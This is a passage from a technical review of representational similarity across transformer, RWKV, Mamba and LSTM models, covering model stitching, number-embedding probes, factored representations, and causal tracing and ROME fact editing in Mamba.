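*NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) stitches together two instruction-tuned models, the recurrent RWKV-4-Raven-7B and the transformer Tulu-Pythia-6.9b. The researchers chose this pair to make the task easy, since both models have 32 layers, a residual width of 4,096 and the same tokenizer, and both were pretrained on the Pile.

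Instead of a separate map for every pair of layers, Kotama and colleagues trained one adapter for all 32 layers. Each model has an encoder E, which maps its residual vectors into a shared space, and a decoder D, which maps them back. With x for a residual vector (rescaled so that each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1) and z for its encoded and normalised version, the training loss is

loss = ‖D_A(z_A + noise) − x_A‖² + ‖D_B(z_B + noise) − x_B‖² + ‖z_A − z_B‖²

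The first two terms train the adapter to recover each model's vectors from the shared space, and the third trains it to give the same token similar encodings in both models. The encoders could also reduce the third term by giving every token nearly the same encoding, which the noise discourages. To translate from RWKV to Pythia, the adapter encodes with RWKV's encoder and decodes with Pythia's, a combination that the loss never trains directly. The adapter is a small nonlinear network with 268.5 million weights, 1.9% as many as the two language models together. Its training data were 2,075 passages of 112 tokens from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses.

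Before fitting the adapter, Kotama and colleagues compared the raw residual streams of all 32 × 32 pairs of layers. Linear CKA averaged 0.05 for layers with the same number and 0.03 for all other pairs. However, a linear map from one layer to the other explained 62% to 94% of the variance for every pair.

These numbers can both be right, because CKA is low when two models spread their variance differently, even if a linear map converts one representation exactly into the other. Very long first-token vectors in Pythia could create this mismatch, especially in passages of 112 tokens, where first tokens make up a larger share of the sample. They might also explain why CKA showed no correspondence by depth here, unlike in the earlier comparisons of Pythia and Mamba. The best match for 26 of RWKV's 32 layers was either Pythia's first layer or its last, where first-token vectors may be shorter.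 Kotama and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The linear fits are also too optimistic, because the researchers measured them on the same 22,400 tokens they used for fitting. On that many tokens, a map with 4,096 inputs would explain about 18% of the variance in pure noise. On new tokens, and with rescaled vectors, affine maps explained 49% of the variance from RWKV to Pythia and 54% from Pythia to RWKV, averaged over five layers. The adapter did slightly better on the same tokens, at 56% and 58%. When the researchers paired each vector with a random token's vector from the other model, the adapter's translations were worse than a constant guess. The two models therefore share token-by-token information, but these maps leave a good part of each model's variance unexplained.

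### How well the stitched models work

Kotama and colleagues tested the stitched models on two sets of multiple-choice science questions, where guessing gets about 25% right. On ARC-Easy, Pythia alone scored 65.3% and RWKV alone 61.8%. The table shows ARC-Easy accuracy for each way of joining the models. In the columns that list the same model twice, the vectors go through that model's own encoder and decoder. These columns measure how much the adapter lowers accuracy when the model doesn't change. The last column is Pythia's accuracy when it skips its remaining layers and answers directly.

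| Layers from the first model | RWKV, then Pythia | Pythia, then Pythia | Pythia, then RWKV | RWKV, then RWKV | Pythia, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.6 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 62.8 | 26.8 |
| 9 | 59.0 | 62.7 | 57.3 | 59.8 | 29.7 |
| 17 | 48.6 | 57.4 | 57.5 | 54.8 | 40.6 |
| 25 | 47.0 | 59.4 | 59.6 | 52.2 | 57.5 |

Every stitched model does far better than guessing but significantly worse than Pythia alone on both question sets. The main result is a model with 5 Pythia layers and 27 RWKV layers, which is about as accurate as RWKV and needs 84.4% less memory for keys and values than Pythia. But RWKV alone needs no such memory. The result is also weak evidence of shared representations, because a vector translated after only five layers may need to encode little more than the token and its immediate context. Mapping Pythia's token embeddings straight into RWKV's sixth layer would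 show how much of the 62.2% comes from token identity.

The row with 17 layers is the most informative. When Pythia stops there, it answers 40.6% of the questions correctly, but passing its vectors to RWKV's last 15 layers raises this to 57.5%. RWKV's late layers can evidently use what Pythia's middle layers have computed. The comparison somewhat favors the stitched model, because Pythia was not trained to answer from layer 17, and a readout trained for that layer would probably do better than 40.6%. After 25 layers the advantage is gone, since Pythia can already answer nearly as well by itself.

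In the other direction, accuracy falls steadily the later the switch from RWKV to Pythia. The adapter recovers 55 to 58% of Pythia's variance at all four switch points, so translation quality does not explain the decline. RWKV is the weaker model on these questions, partly because Pythia's instruction data included tasks from both question sets, so a stitched model that uses RWKV for longer should do worse anyway. Translated representations also seem harder to insert into Pythia than into RWKV. Replacing the adapter with an affine map lowered accuracy by 8 to 23 points when Pythia received the representations, but raised or lowered it by at most 3.4 points when RWKV did.

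The adapter did much worse on text unlike its training data. On Wikipedia articles, RWKV alone had a perplexity of 11.33 and Pythia alone 16.22, compared with 45.00 for the model with 5 Pythia layers and 27 RWKV layers and 93.87 for the one with 5 RWKV layers and 27 Pythia layers. On Alpaca text, these two stitched models had perplexities of only 3.85 and 6.40.

For the model that ends in RWKV, an affine map fitted on Wikipedia text reduced the perplexity from 45.00 to 21.73, so much of the damage came from the adapter's narrow training data. At a perplexity of 21.73, the loss is about 27% higher than that of RWKV alone. Chen and colleagues' stitch from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M also had a loss 27% higher than its receiver's. The comparison is rough because the two experiments use different texts and join the models at different depths, but it gives no sign that stitching a transformer to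 RWKV raises the loss more than stitching two transformers. Kotama and colleagues did not run their method on two transformers, which would have let them measure the effect of changing architecture. They also trained only one adapter from one random seed.

RWKV's sparse features matched Pythia's less well than Mamba's did, so the same experiment with Mamba might work better.

### Five models at the final layer

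The best point at which to stitch two models together may depend on where their representations are most similar. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) compared Mamba-1.4B with four transformers (Pythia-1.4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-1B) at five depths. They wrote two sets of 200 short texts and averaged each model's vectors over the tokens of each text. The main analysis left out program code and foreign languages, which every model places far from everything else. Their score is the share of the remaining 160 texts that have the same nearest neighbour in both models.

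At the final layer, the four pairs that include Mamba were the weakest of the ten in both sets, though all were far above chance. Mamba's pairs averaged 0.230 on the first set and 0.306 on the second, while pairs of transformers averaged 0.388 and 0.474. But at three-quarters depth, the two groups differed by only 0.014 and 0.004. Mamba's lower agreement with transformers is therefore mostly a feature of the last layer in this study.

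The researchers then checked how much each model's nearest neighbours change on entering the last layer. The agreement between a layer's neighbours and the previous layer's fell by 0.31 to 0.59 in Pythia, SmolLM2 and OLMo, and by about 0.1 in Mamba. The three transformers also changed in similar ways. Their shifts in how text categories relate to each other correlated with one another at 0.33 to 0.77, whereas Mamba's shifts correlated with those of the other models at −0.36 to 0.34.

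This does not fully explain the gap. Qwen's neighbours changed even less than Mamba's at the last layer, yet Qwen matched the other transformers better than Mamba did. Averaging over tokens may also put Mamba at a disadvantage, because its last-token vector separated the text categories better than its average did. Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge this, and repeating the comparison with last-token vectors for Mamba would show how much the averaging matters.

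The models look more similar when compared through linear maps. Gabriel and colleagues fitted a map between the final layers of every pair of models, in each direction, and tested whether a translated vector landed closest to the same text's vector among 32 new texts. Accuracy averaged 0.82 for one set and 0.85 for the other, against 0.03 by chance. The best map, at 0.97, was between Mamba and SmolLM2. They suggest that Mamba's activations are rotated or scaled differently from the transformers'. A rotation or uniform scaling would leave the nearest neighbours unchanged, so the difference would have to be an uneven stretch or a shift of all the activations. Picking the right text out of 32 is also a much easier test than agreeing on the nearest of 159.

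Gabriel and colleagues also built a common space for all five models, using only one rotation per model after reducing each to its main directions. It beat the linear maps at the final layer, with accuracies of 0.91 and 0.93, but was much worse in the middle layers, at 0.26 to 0.40 against 0.56 to 0.67. The space had limits like those of NinaXander's adapter. When fitted to ordinary prose, it found the right match among ten candidates for only 30% of mathematical expressions, but for 90% of commands and lists.

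This failure also occurs between transformers. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, fitted linear maps between 20 pairs of transformers. Maps fitted on questions about common misconceptions had an average R² of −3.83 on arithmetic problems, much worse than always guessing the average vector. They conclude that models use separate subspaces for the two kinds of reasoning, but a map with millions of weights fitted on fewer than 600 questions would probably generalise badly even if the subspaces were the same.

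### Good fits that the receiver cannot use

A map between models can reproduce most of a vector and still lose the part that the receiving model's later layers need. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, fitted a linear map from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M at two-thirds depth. The translated vectors had an average cosine of 0.97 with the real ones and explained 88% of their variance, after scaling the real vectors to length 1. They then replaced Pythia-410M's own vectors with the translated ones while it answered multi-step reasoning questions.

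Pythia-410M alone answered 8.8% of the 396 questions correctly. With the translated vectors it answered 0.25% correctly, and rescaling them to the right length raised this only to 0.8%. Inserting Pythia-410M's own vectors by the same procedure changed nothing, so the procedure itself did not cause the drop. The baseline is low, but a fall from 35 correct answers to about 3 is hard to attribute to chance.

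The cosine of 0.97 is less impressive if all tokens share a large common component. If the average cosine between tokens is 0.9, as in GPT-Neo-2.7B, one fixed vector would have a cosine of about 0.95 with every token. A map could therefore score well by reproducing the shared component while getting most of the differences between tokens wrong. In NinaXander's shared space, too, a component common to all tokens makes up 65% of the squared length, so Kotama and colleagues subtract it before reporting their correlation of 0.90. The failure also does not show that the two Pythias are incompatible, since Chen and colleagues' maps between two other Pythias worked moderately well, and how researchers fit the map seems to matter a great deal.

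Armstrong and colleagues took questions that one transformer answered correctly and another did not, and inserted translated activations from the successful model into the other. Across 20 pairs of models, this corrected 14% to 50% of the answers about misconceptions, but they found no relationship between a pair's correction rate and how well its translation fit (the correlation with R² was −0.07). The correction rates are the best of 128 settings for each pair, so they are too high, and choosing the best setting adds noise that could hide a weak relationship.

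Compatibility may also vary sharply among transformers. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, fitted a linear map from each of several candidate models to Llama-3.2-3B and used the translated vectors to find the matching text among 4,096 texts. Every candidate scored either at least 90% or at most 5%. If compatibility varies this much, a single pair like RWKV and Pythia cannot show how much the change of architecture reduces it. Kim and colleagues kept only the models that passed, and report that the upper layers of one can make predictions from another's translated activations. However, they replaced only the last token's vector, so the receiving model kept its own vectors for all the earlier tokens.

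The opposite error is also possible, because a stitched model can work well when the two models represent different information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one image model to recognise plain patches of colour and another to recognise grey handwritten digits. They stitched the colour model into the digit model with a map trained to turn each colour into one of the ten digit classes. The combination reached 100% accuracy even though the images contained no digits. Random noise arranged in ten clusters also worked, because the map only needed to send each cluster to a region that the digit model assigns to a single class.

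This is less of a worry for NinaXander, because Kotama and colleagues trained their adapter to match activations, not to produce correct answers. A language model also has to distinguish tens of thousands of possible next tokens instead of ten classes. A working stitch of this kind is therefore better evidence that the receiver can compute with the sender's vectors than a similarity score is. Stitching an untrained RWKV into Pythia, a control that Bansal and colleagues ran with image networks, would show how much of the success depends on what RWKV learned.

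Even a perfect stitch would not show how the two models store and retrieve information from earlier text, because the map translates only the residual stream. In the model with 17 Pythia layers and 15 RWKV layers, the Pythia layers look up keys and values as usual, and the RWKV layers build their own fixed-size states from the translated vectors. The stitched model's accuracy shows that RWKV can build useful states from vectors that attention helped to produce, but not that Pythia and RWKV would retrieve the same fact in the same way.

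## How transformers, linear RNNs and LSTMs represent numbers

Most comparisons so far used finished models from different developers, so a difference between two of them could come from their architecture, training recipe or skill. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, two linear RNNs (Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2) and an LSTM on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They then compared how the models represent the numbers from 0 to 999. Numbers suit a controlled test because it is clear what a useful representation should contain, such as whether a number is even and what its last digit is.

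All four models use Llama 3's tokenizer, which has a single token for each of these numbers. Each model therefore learns a vector e(n) of 1,024 coordinates for every n and looks it up before its first layer. After its last layer, the model uses the same vectors to score the possible next tokens. The vectors lie outside the layers, so the architecture can affect them only through training.

### Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10

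A Fourier transform measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each possible period. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) introduced this analysis for number vectors. Fu and colleagues put the N = 1,000 vectors in order of n and compute, for each frequency ν = k/N,

F_ν = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn)

where the sum runs over n from 0 to 999. The power at that frequency is ‖F_ν‖², which adds up all the coordinates, and the period is T = 1/ν. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, and all the others are zero. All the power is then at ν = 1/2, which is period 2. A coordinate that depends only on the last digit has power at period 10 and at shorter periods that divide the cycle, such as 5. A spike is a frequency with much more power than its neighbours.

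Every system that Fu and colleagues examined has spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. These include transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, the state-space models Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that learn one vector per word from the words that appear near it. The same spikes appeared without a model, when the researchers replaced each vector with the token's frequency in the training text, probably because people write round numbers such as 20, 50 and 300 more often than nearby numbers.

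Fu and colleagues call this shared pattern spectral convergence, but at least one transformer is an exception. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) found that the number vectors of OLMo 2 32B only weakly resemble the wave-like pattern of other models. The model still got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, so a transformer can do arithmetic well without a strong wave-like pattern in its number vectors.

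### Reading the remainder with a probe

The second test is whether a linear probe can read n mod T, the remainder when n is divided by T, from e(n). For T = 10 this is the last digit. Fu and colleagues score the probe with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the accuracy of guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

A kappa of 0% means the probe performs at chance, and 100% means it is perfect. At T = 10, a kappa of 85% corresponds to an accuracy of 86.5%.

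The probe is trained on 900 numbers and tested on the other 100. The split matters because a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of 1,000 vectors in 1,024 dimensions, even a random one. Success on the held-out numbers shows that the vectors follow a rule. Fu and colleagues call this second property geometric convergence.

These are the kappas at period 10, in percent, for the two optimizers (algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training) that they tried:

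| Model | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not reported | about 0 |
| LSTM with residual connections | not reported | 39 |

A probe can usually read a number's last digit from the vectors of the transformer and both linear RNNs. With the plain LSTM's vectors, the probe scores at chance, even though their power at period 10 is larger than the transformer's. Raw token frequencies also score at chance. Two classical methods trained on the same text, word2vec and a table of word co-occurrences called PPMI, fall in between at 29.3 and 27.1.

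The ranking of the first three models depends on the optimizer: the transformer leads with Muon and Mamba-2 leads with AdamW. Switching optimizers changes the transformer's score by 13 points, while the largest gap between the three architectures under either optimizer is 10 points. Fu and colleagues also appear to have trained each model only once, so these gaps can't be compared with the variation between seeds. The results therefore give no reason to think that attention produces better number vectors than a fixed-size state does.

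### How a spike can exist without readable digits

Fu and colleagues explain the LSTM's result with a theorem about two kinds of spread. Let C_r be the numbers with remainder r, μ_r the average of their vectors and μ the average of all the vectors. Then

S_B = (1/T) Σ_r (μ_r − μ)(μ_r − μ)ᵀ

S_W = (1/N) Σ_r Σ_{n in C_r} (e(n) − μ_r)(e(n) − μ_r)ᵀ

S_B describes how far apart the class averages are, and S_W how far the members of each class scatter around their own average. Let Φ_T be the total power at frequencies 1/T, 2/T, …, (T − 1)/T. When T divides N, Theorem 1 has two parts:

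1. Without any power at these frequencies (Φ_T = 0), the class averages all coincide (S_B = 0), and a linear probe can only guess the remainder.
2. For any T ≥ 2, any C > 0 and any ε > 0, there are vectors with Φ_T > C for which no linear classifier is more than ε above the chance accuracy of 1/T.

Fourier power at period T is necessary for reading the remainder, but no amount of it is sufficient. Because trace(S_B) = Φ_T / N, this power measures only how far apart the class averages are, and the scatter within each class does not affect it.

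An example with T = 10 makes this concrete. Write each number as n = 10m + r, so that 347 has r = 7 and m = 34. Let its embedding be one number instead of a vector:

e(n) = A r + B m

With A fixed at 1 and B varying, the best possible classifier on a line divides it into at most ten intervals, one for each digit.

| B | Embeddings of numbers ending in 7 | Φ₁₀ | Power at period 10 compared with neighbouring frequencies | S_B / S_W | Best linear accuracy |
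|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7 to 7.099 | 8,250 | about 100 million times | 9,900 | 100% |
| 1 | 7 to 106 | 8,250 | about 100 times | 0.0099 | 10.9% |
| 10 | 7 to 997 | 8,250 | about the same | 0.000099 | 10.9% |

With B = 0.001, the numbers form ten tight groups and a probe reads the last digit perfectly. With B = 1, the ten numbers 410, 401, 392, ..., 329 have different last digits but the same embedding, 41, so no probe can tell them apart. The spike at period 10 is still about 100 times as high as its surroundings.

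The theorem is about the amount of power, not whether the plots show a spike. In the last row, B = 10 makes the embedding simply n, which has no spike, but Φ₁₀ is still 8,250. The published proof uses B > 9A, where power at period 10 is at most about 1.2 times that of neighbouring frequencies. The row with B = 1 shows that the conclusion also holds when the spike is obvious.

The example works only because both terms lie along the same line. If A and B were vectors on independent axes, as the web summary of *Convergent Evolution* describes them, a probe could ignore the B axis and read r perfectly.

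Part 1 is slightly too strong. If the numbers 0 to 5 have the embeddings −1, 1, −1, 1, 2 and −2, the even and odd numbers both average 0, so Φ₂ = 0, but a threshold at zero still classifies four of the six correctly. The argument does show that the class averages coincide, which removes the difference a probe usually relies on.

For real vectors with many coordinates, the relevant quantity is λ, the largest ratio of between-class to within-class spread along any direction. Fu and colleagues show that

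Φ_T / (N (T − 1) λ_max(S_W)) ≤ λ ≤ Φ_T / (N λ_min(S_W))

where λ_max(S_W) and λ_min(S_W) are the largest and smallest within-class spreads over all directions. Their quotient is the condition number of S_W. It is 8,569 for the 12-layer LSTM, so at T = 10 the two bounds are a factor of about 77,000 apart. Such a wide range permits a good probe as well as a useless one. What decides the matter is whether the periodic signal lies along directions in which numbers with the same last digit already differ a lot. In the LSTM it evidently does, because its λ is about a hundredth of the transformer's.

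### Residual connections and the LSTM

Fu and colleagues first tried a 4-layer LSTM, which did no better than the 12-layer one, and concluded that the failure comes from the architecture and not from a lack of capacity. But removing layers cannot show whether a larger LSTM would succeed. The 12-layer LSTM is also the smallest of the four models, with 101 million weights outside the token table, against 185 to 189 million for the others. It has no normalisation layers, and it is the only one they trained with dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training.

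Adding residual connections to the LSTM is a better test because it changes only one thing. The condition number fell to 1,048, and kappa rose from chance to 85 at period 2 and 39 at period 10. These kappa values are still well below the transformer's, but recurrence alone cannot explain the plain LSTM's failure. All three successful models have a residual stream, which may plausibly help by giving the training signal a direct path back to the token table, although nobody has tested this.

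Recurrent networks without residual connections can also learn usable periodic structure when the task requires it. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained a one-layer recurrent network without gates on addition modulo 113. The network learned to represent each number a as cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113) for six values of k, and to combine these into the corresponding cosines and sines for the sum of the two inputs. Earlier researchers had found the same method in a one-layer transformer. Removing any one of the six frequencies left accuracy above 99%, removing four lowered it to 28.3%, and removing all six lowered it to chance (0.885%). These removals show that the network uses the frequencies, which neither a spike nor a probe can establish.

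Fu and colleagues found something similar in transformers trained only on addition. Training on sums of up to nine digits produced the spikes and near-perfect probes with both optimizers. The tokenizer splits such numbers into groups of three digits, so each output token is a sum modulo 1,000, and the model has to learn remainders. When every number and sum fitted into one token, the task did not involve remainders, and the vectors varied with the optimizer and the random seed.

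The LSTM's result also covers only the token table, so a later layer might still work out whether a number is even. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) trained probes on Llama's hidden states while the model added two numbers, and found clear signals for the sum at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 from about layer 15. Probing the LSTM's layers the same way would show whether it lacks the information altogether or only leaves it out of the table.

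Even with this limit, the LSTM clearly shares a surface pattern with the transformer but not a usable structure. Its spectrum closely resembles that of the raw token frequencies, so its vectors probably hold little about numbers beyond how common they are. Comparing only the spikes in the spectra would have made the two models look like a match, and CKA can mislead in the same way.

### Which parts of the text matter

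To find out where the readable structure comes from, Fu and colleagues kept the transformer and the Muon optimizer fixed and altered the training data. In some runs they cut the text into short windows, and in others they limited how many number tokens could interact. They also replaced the numbers in each text with a run of numbers from other documents, or replaced every number with one drawn at random according to overall number frequencies.

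| Training data | Kappa at period 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most 8 interacting numbers | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 interacting numbers | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| No interacting numbers | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Numbers redrawn at random | about 0 |

The spikes were nearly the same in every run, including the last. Kappa fell gradually, so the model seems to combine several sources of information. The words around a number help, because numbers from other documents lower kappa to 28.8 even though their order still looks natural. Nearby numbers and longer context also help.

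Changing the data takes the transformer's kappa from 85 to 0, while replacing the transformer with a linear RNN changes it by at most 10 points. The plain LSTM is the exception. It scored at chance after training on complete passages, whereas a transformer that could use only the previous token reached 40.6, so the LSTM's training text contained enough information. The comparison is a little uneven because the LSTM trained with AdamW, but a 13-point difference between optimizers can't account for a 40-point gap.

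Fu and colleagues ran the damaged data only through the transformer. Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet may have reached similar scores by relying on different parts of the text, for instance more on neighbouring words and less on distant numbers. Repeating the short-window runs on Mamba-2 would test this with modest compute.

Work on other concepts supports the idea that the data supplies much of this structure. How often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove that this symmetry makes word embeddings place the months in a circle, as language models also do. The circle survives even without the sentences that mention two months, if some hidden variable governs how words occur together. Time of year could be that variable, since it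 affects which other words surround each month. The kappa of 45 for a transformer whose numbers never interact fits this account, because words such as "percent" or "o'clock" can still link them.

Fu and colleagues also tested whether the structure helps a model learn. They fine-tuned two transformers on addition, one previously trained on the original text and the other on text with randomly redrawn numbers. The first learned faster. This is weak evidence that readable remainders were the cause, because randomly redrawing the numbers also removes nearly everything else a model could learn about them, including their size.

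### Number vectors in pretrained models

The probes work much better on larger models. These are kappas in percent for some of the eight pretrained models that Fu and colleagues tested. Negative values are below chance.

| Model | Type | mod 2 | mod 3 | mod 7 | mod 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | Transformer | 99.8 | −10.4 | −12.8 | 99.4 |
| Mamba-2.8B | State-space | 99.8 | 99.4 | 5.7 | 99.9 |
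| Llama-3.2-3B | Transformer | 100.0 | 73.7 | −10.1 | 99.9 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | State-space | 100.0 | 48.5 | −8.1 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Transformer | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | Transformer | 100.0 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 99.9 |

Remainders modulo 2 and 10, which depend only on the last digit, are almost perfectly readable in both families. Remainders modulo 3 and 7 depend on the other digits too, and on these the models differ, but neither family is consistently better. Mamba-2.8B is far ahead of a Llama model of about the same size on mod 3, and Falcon-Mamba-7B is far behind a Llama of similar size. These models had different training data and tokenizers, so the differences are weak evidence about architecture. Pythia-2.8B would be a fairer comparison for Mamba-2.8B because they share training data and a tokenizer, but it is not among the eight models.

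Different transformers agree closely on number vectors. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that the number vectors in all of them had the same 63 strongest frequencies. Given the LSTM result, that agreement alone is weak evidence. The paper's probes are stronger evidence because they recovered a number's exact value from most layers, with over 90% accuracy in the majority of cases. No one has run the same probes on recurrent models.

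Attention and a fixed-size state should differ most on tasks that involve memory, but a further test by Fu and colleagues gives little information about how either kind of model combines the parts of a long number. They used numbers of up to six digits, which span two or three tokens, and probed a middle layer at the last token. Mamba-2.8B scored 98.7 on mod 1,000 and Llama-3.2-3B scored 92.1. Fu and colleagues argue that the model has to carry information across tokens to succeed. However, the last token is enough for mod 2, 5 and 10, because it always contains the last digit. It is also enough for mod 1,000 when a tokenizer splits a six-digit number into two groups of three. Mod 7 does depend on all the digits, and every model scored close to chance on it.

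### Five hidden processes in one sequence

Nobody knows the ideal representation for natural text, but researchers can calculate it for artificial sequences. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated sequences from five small random processes running in parallel. Each process has a hidden state and emits one of three or four symbols at every step. The generator combines the five symbols into one of 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens. The model receives only these tokens, with nothing to indicate that they have five parts.

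A model that predicts well has to keep an estimate of each hidden state, and each estimate takes two numbers. It could store the five estimates separately in 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, which Shai and colleagues call a factored representation, or store a joint estimate covering every combination of states in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. The factored form loses no information when the processes are independent. To see which form a network uses, the researchers counted how many principal components cover 95% of the variance in its activations. This count should be 10 for the factored form and about 135 for the joint form.

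The transformer needed 11 dimensions. A recurrent network without gates needed 10 when its state had 32 numbers and about 16 when it had 64. An LSTM with a state of 32 numbers spread its variance more evenly and resembled an ungated network about twice its size. Shai and colleagues conclude that the result partly generalises to recurrent networks, whose preference for few dimensions is less sharp. They leave open whether training dynamics or a built-in bias explains the difference.

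The small networks are weak evidence of a preference for the factored form, because the joint form needs 135 dimensions and their states have only 32 or 64. A recurrent network with a 256-dimensional state is a fairer test, but Shai and colleagues report only that its variance curve is much closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one. Transformers with 480 dimensions, also more than enough for the joint form, still learned the factored one.

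Linear regression recovered the estimates for all five processes from every network, including the LSTMs. This reverses the result for numbers, where the LSTM shared the transformer's surface pattern but lacked the readable structure. Here the LSTM has the readable structure, but its variance is distributed differently. Counting only dimensions would have overstated the gap between the architectures. Shai and colleagues also checked that the five estimates occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces in the transformer. They report no such check for the recurrent networks, so an LSTM might hold all five estimates but mix them in a way that the transformer does not.

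## Facts stored in the weights of Mamba and transformers

A model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Paris" must have learned the fact in training and stored it in its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Probing on LAMA facts found similar information in Mamba and Pythia, but probes cannot show which layers a model relies on to produce a fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) used causal interventions to compare these layers in Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B.

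### Tracing a fact through the layers

Their method, causal tracing, patches one vector at a time, covering every layer and token. The clean run uses "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and the corrupted run uses the same sentence about the Colosseum. The patched run uses the corrupted prompt with one vector from the clean run. If p is the probability of "Paris" in each run, the indirect effect of that vector is

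IE = (p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

Suppose p is 0.80 in the clean run, 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.62 in the patched run (invented numbers). The indirect effect is (0.62 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.77, so patching this one vector restores about three quarters of the lost probability.

Sen Sharma and colleagues averaged the effect over 400 facts of six kinds, such as a landmark's city or a company's headquarters. Two places in Mamba's residual stream mattered, the last token of the subject ("Tower") in the early and middle layers and the last token of the prompt ("in") in the late layers. The late effect is unsurprising because the model computes its prediction from that vector, but the early effect means that the vector for "Tower" already contains what the later layers need to answer "Paris".

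The effect at the subject's last token is strong until about layer 46 of 64, then becomes negligible as the effect at the prompt's last token jumps to 1. The fact therefore moves from one token to the other about 72% of the way through the network. Transformers have the same two sites, but the change is sharper in Mamba than in Pythia.

The components inside the layers match less well. In transformers, the feed-forward networks have strong effects at the early site, and attention has strong effects at the late site. The output of Mamba's convolution and state update resembles attention in that it matters mainly at the late site, but no part of the Mamba block matters only at the early site. The gate comes closest, but its effect is very weak.

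Sen Sharma and colleagues attribute a large role to W_o, the matrix that writes each block's result back to the residual stream. At the early site, restoring the block's whole output had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of restoring the gate and the state-space output separately. However, the block multiplies those two parts, which could produce the excess without any special role for W_o. For example, if the gate and the state-space output are both 2 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run, their product is 4 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run. Restoring either part alone raises the product to 2, which recovers a third of the difference. The separate effects therefore add up to two thirds, while restoring both parts recovers the full difference.

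### Changing a fact with a rank-one edit

If a fact sits in a particular matrix, changing that matrix should change the fact. Sen Sharma and colleagues tried this with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues had developed for transformers. ROME treats a matrix W as a memory that turns an input vector, the key, into an output vector, the value. To make a model answer "England" when asked which country Emmanuel Macron is president of, it takes the key k at the last token of "Emmanuel Macron" and uses gradient descent to find a value v that produces the new answer. It then adds to W the matrix

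Δ = (v − W k) uᵀ / (uᵀ k)

Multiplying out gives (W + Δ) k = v, so the edited matrix returns the new value v for the key k. ROME chooses u to overlap little with typical keys for other subjects, so their values barely change. Δ has rank one because it is the product of one column and one row.

In Pythia, the edit changes the last matrix of a feed-forward network. Mamba has no such network, so Sen Sharma and colleagues tried editing each of the block's three projection matrices: the one that feeds the convolution and state, the one that feeds the gate, and W_o. They tested 2,000 edits, checking whether the new answer became more probable than the old one, whether this held for paraphrases, and whether similar subjects kept their own answers.

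Edits to all three matrices worked well over a range of early and middle layers. Edits to W_o worked best, though their score fell after about layer 43, around where the fact leaves the subject's last token. Edits to the gate's matrix failed abruptly at some middle layers, and early edits to the matrix feeding the state did not carry over well to paraphrases.

These edits are weak evidence about where Mamba stored the original fact, because a strong enough new association can override an old one stored elsewhere. Hase and colleagues had found in transformers that the layers with the largest tracing effects are not necessarily the best ones to edit. The results show that researchers can locate and change a fact in Mamba by much the same means as in Pythia, but the underlying computation could still differ. Pythia's edited feed-forward matrix works on one token's vector at a time, whereas Mamba's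 W_o also writes out information the block has gathered from earlier tokens.

Sen Sharma and colleagues also tested how the late layers extract the answer from the subject's vector s. For each relation, they replaced this part of the computation with a linear approximation, β J s + b, estimated from five examples, where J is the average derivative of the model's output vector with respect to s and β is a scaling factor. The approximation gave the model's answer for more than half the facts in 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia. It failed in both models for relations with many possible answers, so a large part of the recall in each model isn't linear in this sense.

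### Cutting the path between two tokens

Tracing shows where a fact is, but not which connections carry it from the subject to the end of the prompt. In a transformer, researchers test a connection with attention knockout, which sets the attention weight from one token to another to zero. Mamba has no explicit attention weights, but unrolling its state update gives a sum over tokens, and researchers can subtract one token's term from that sum.

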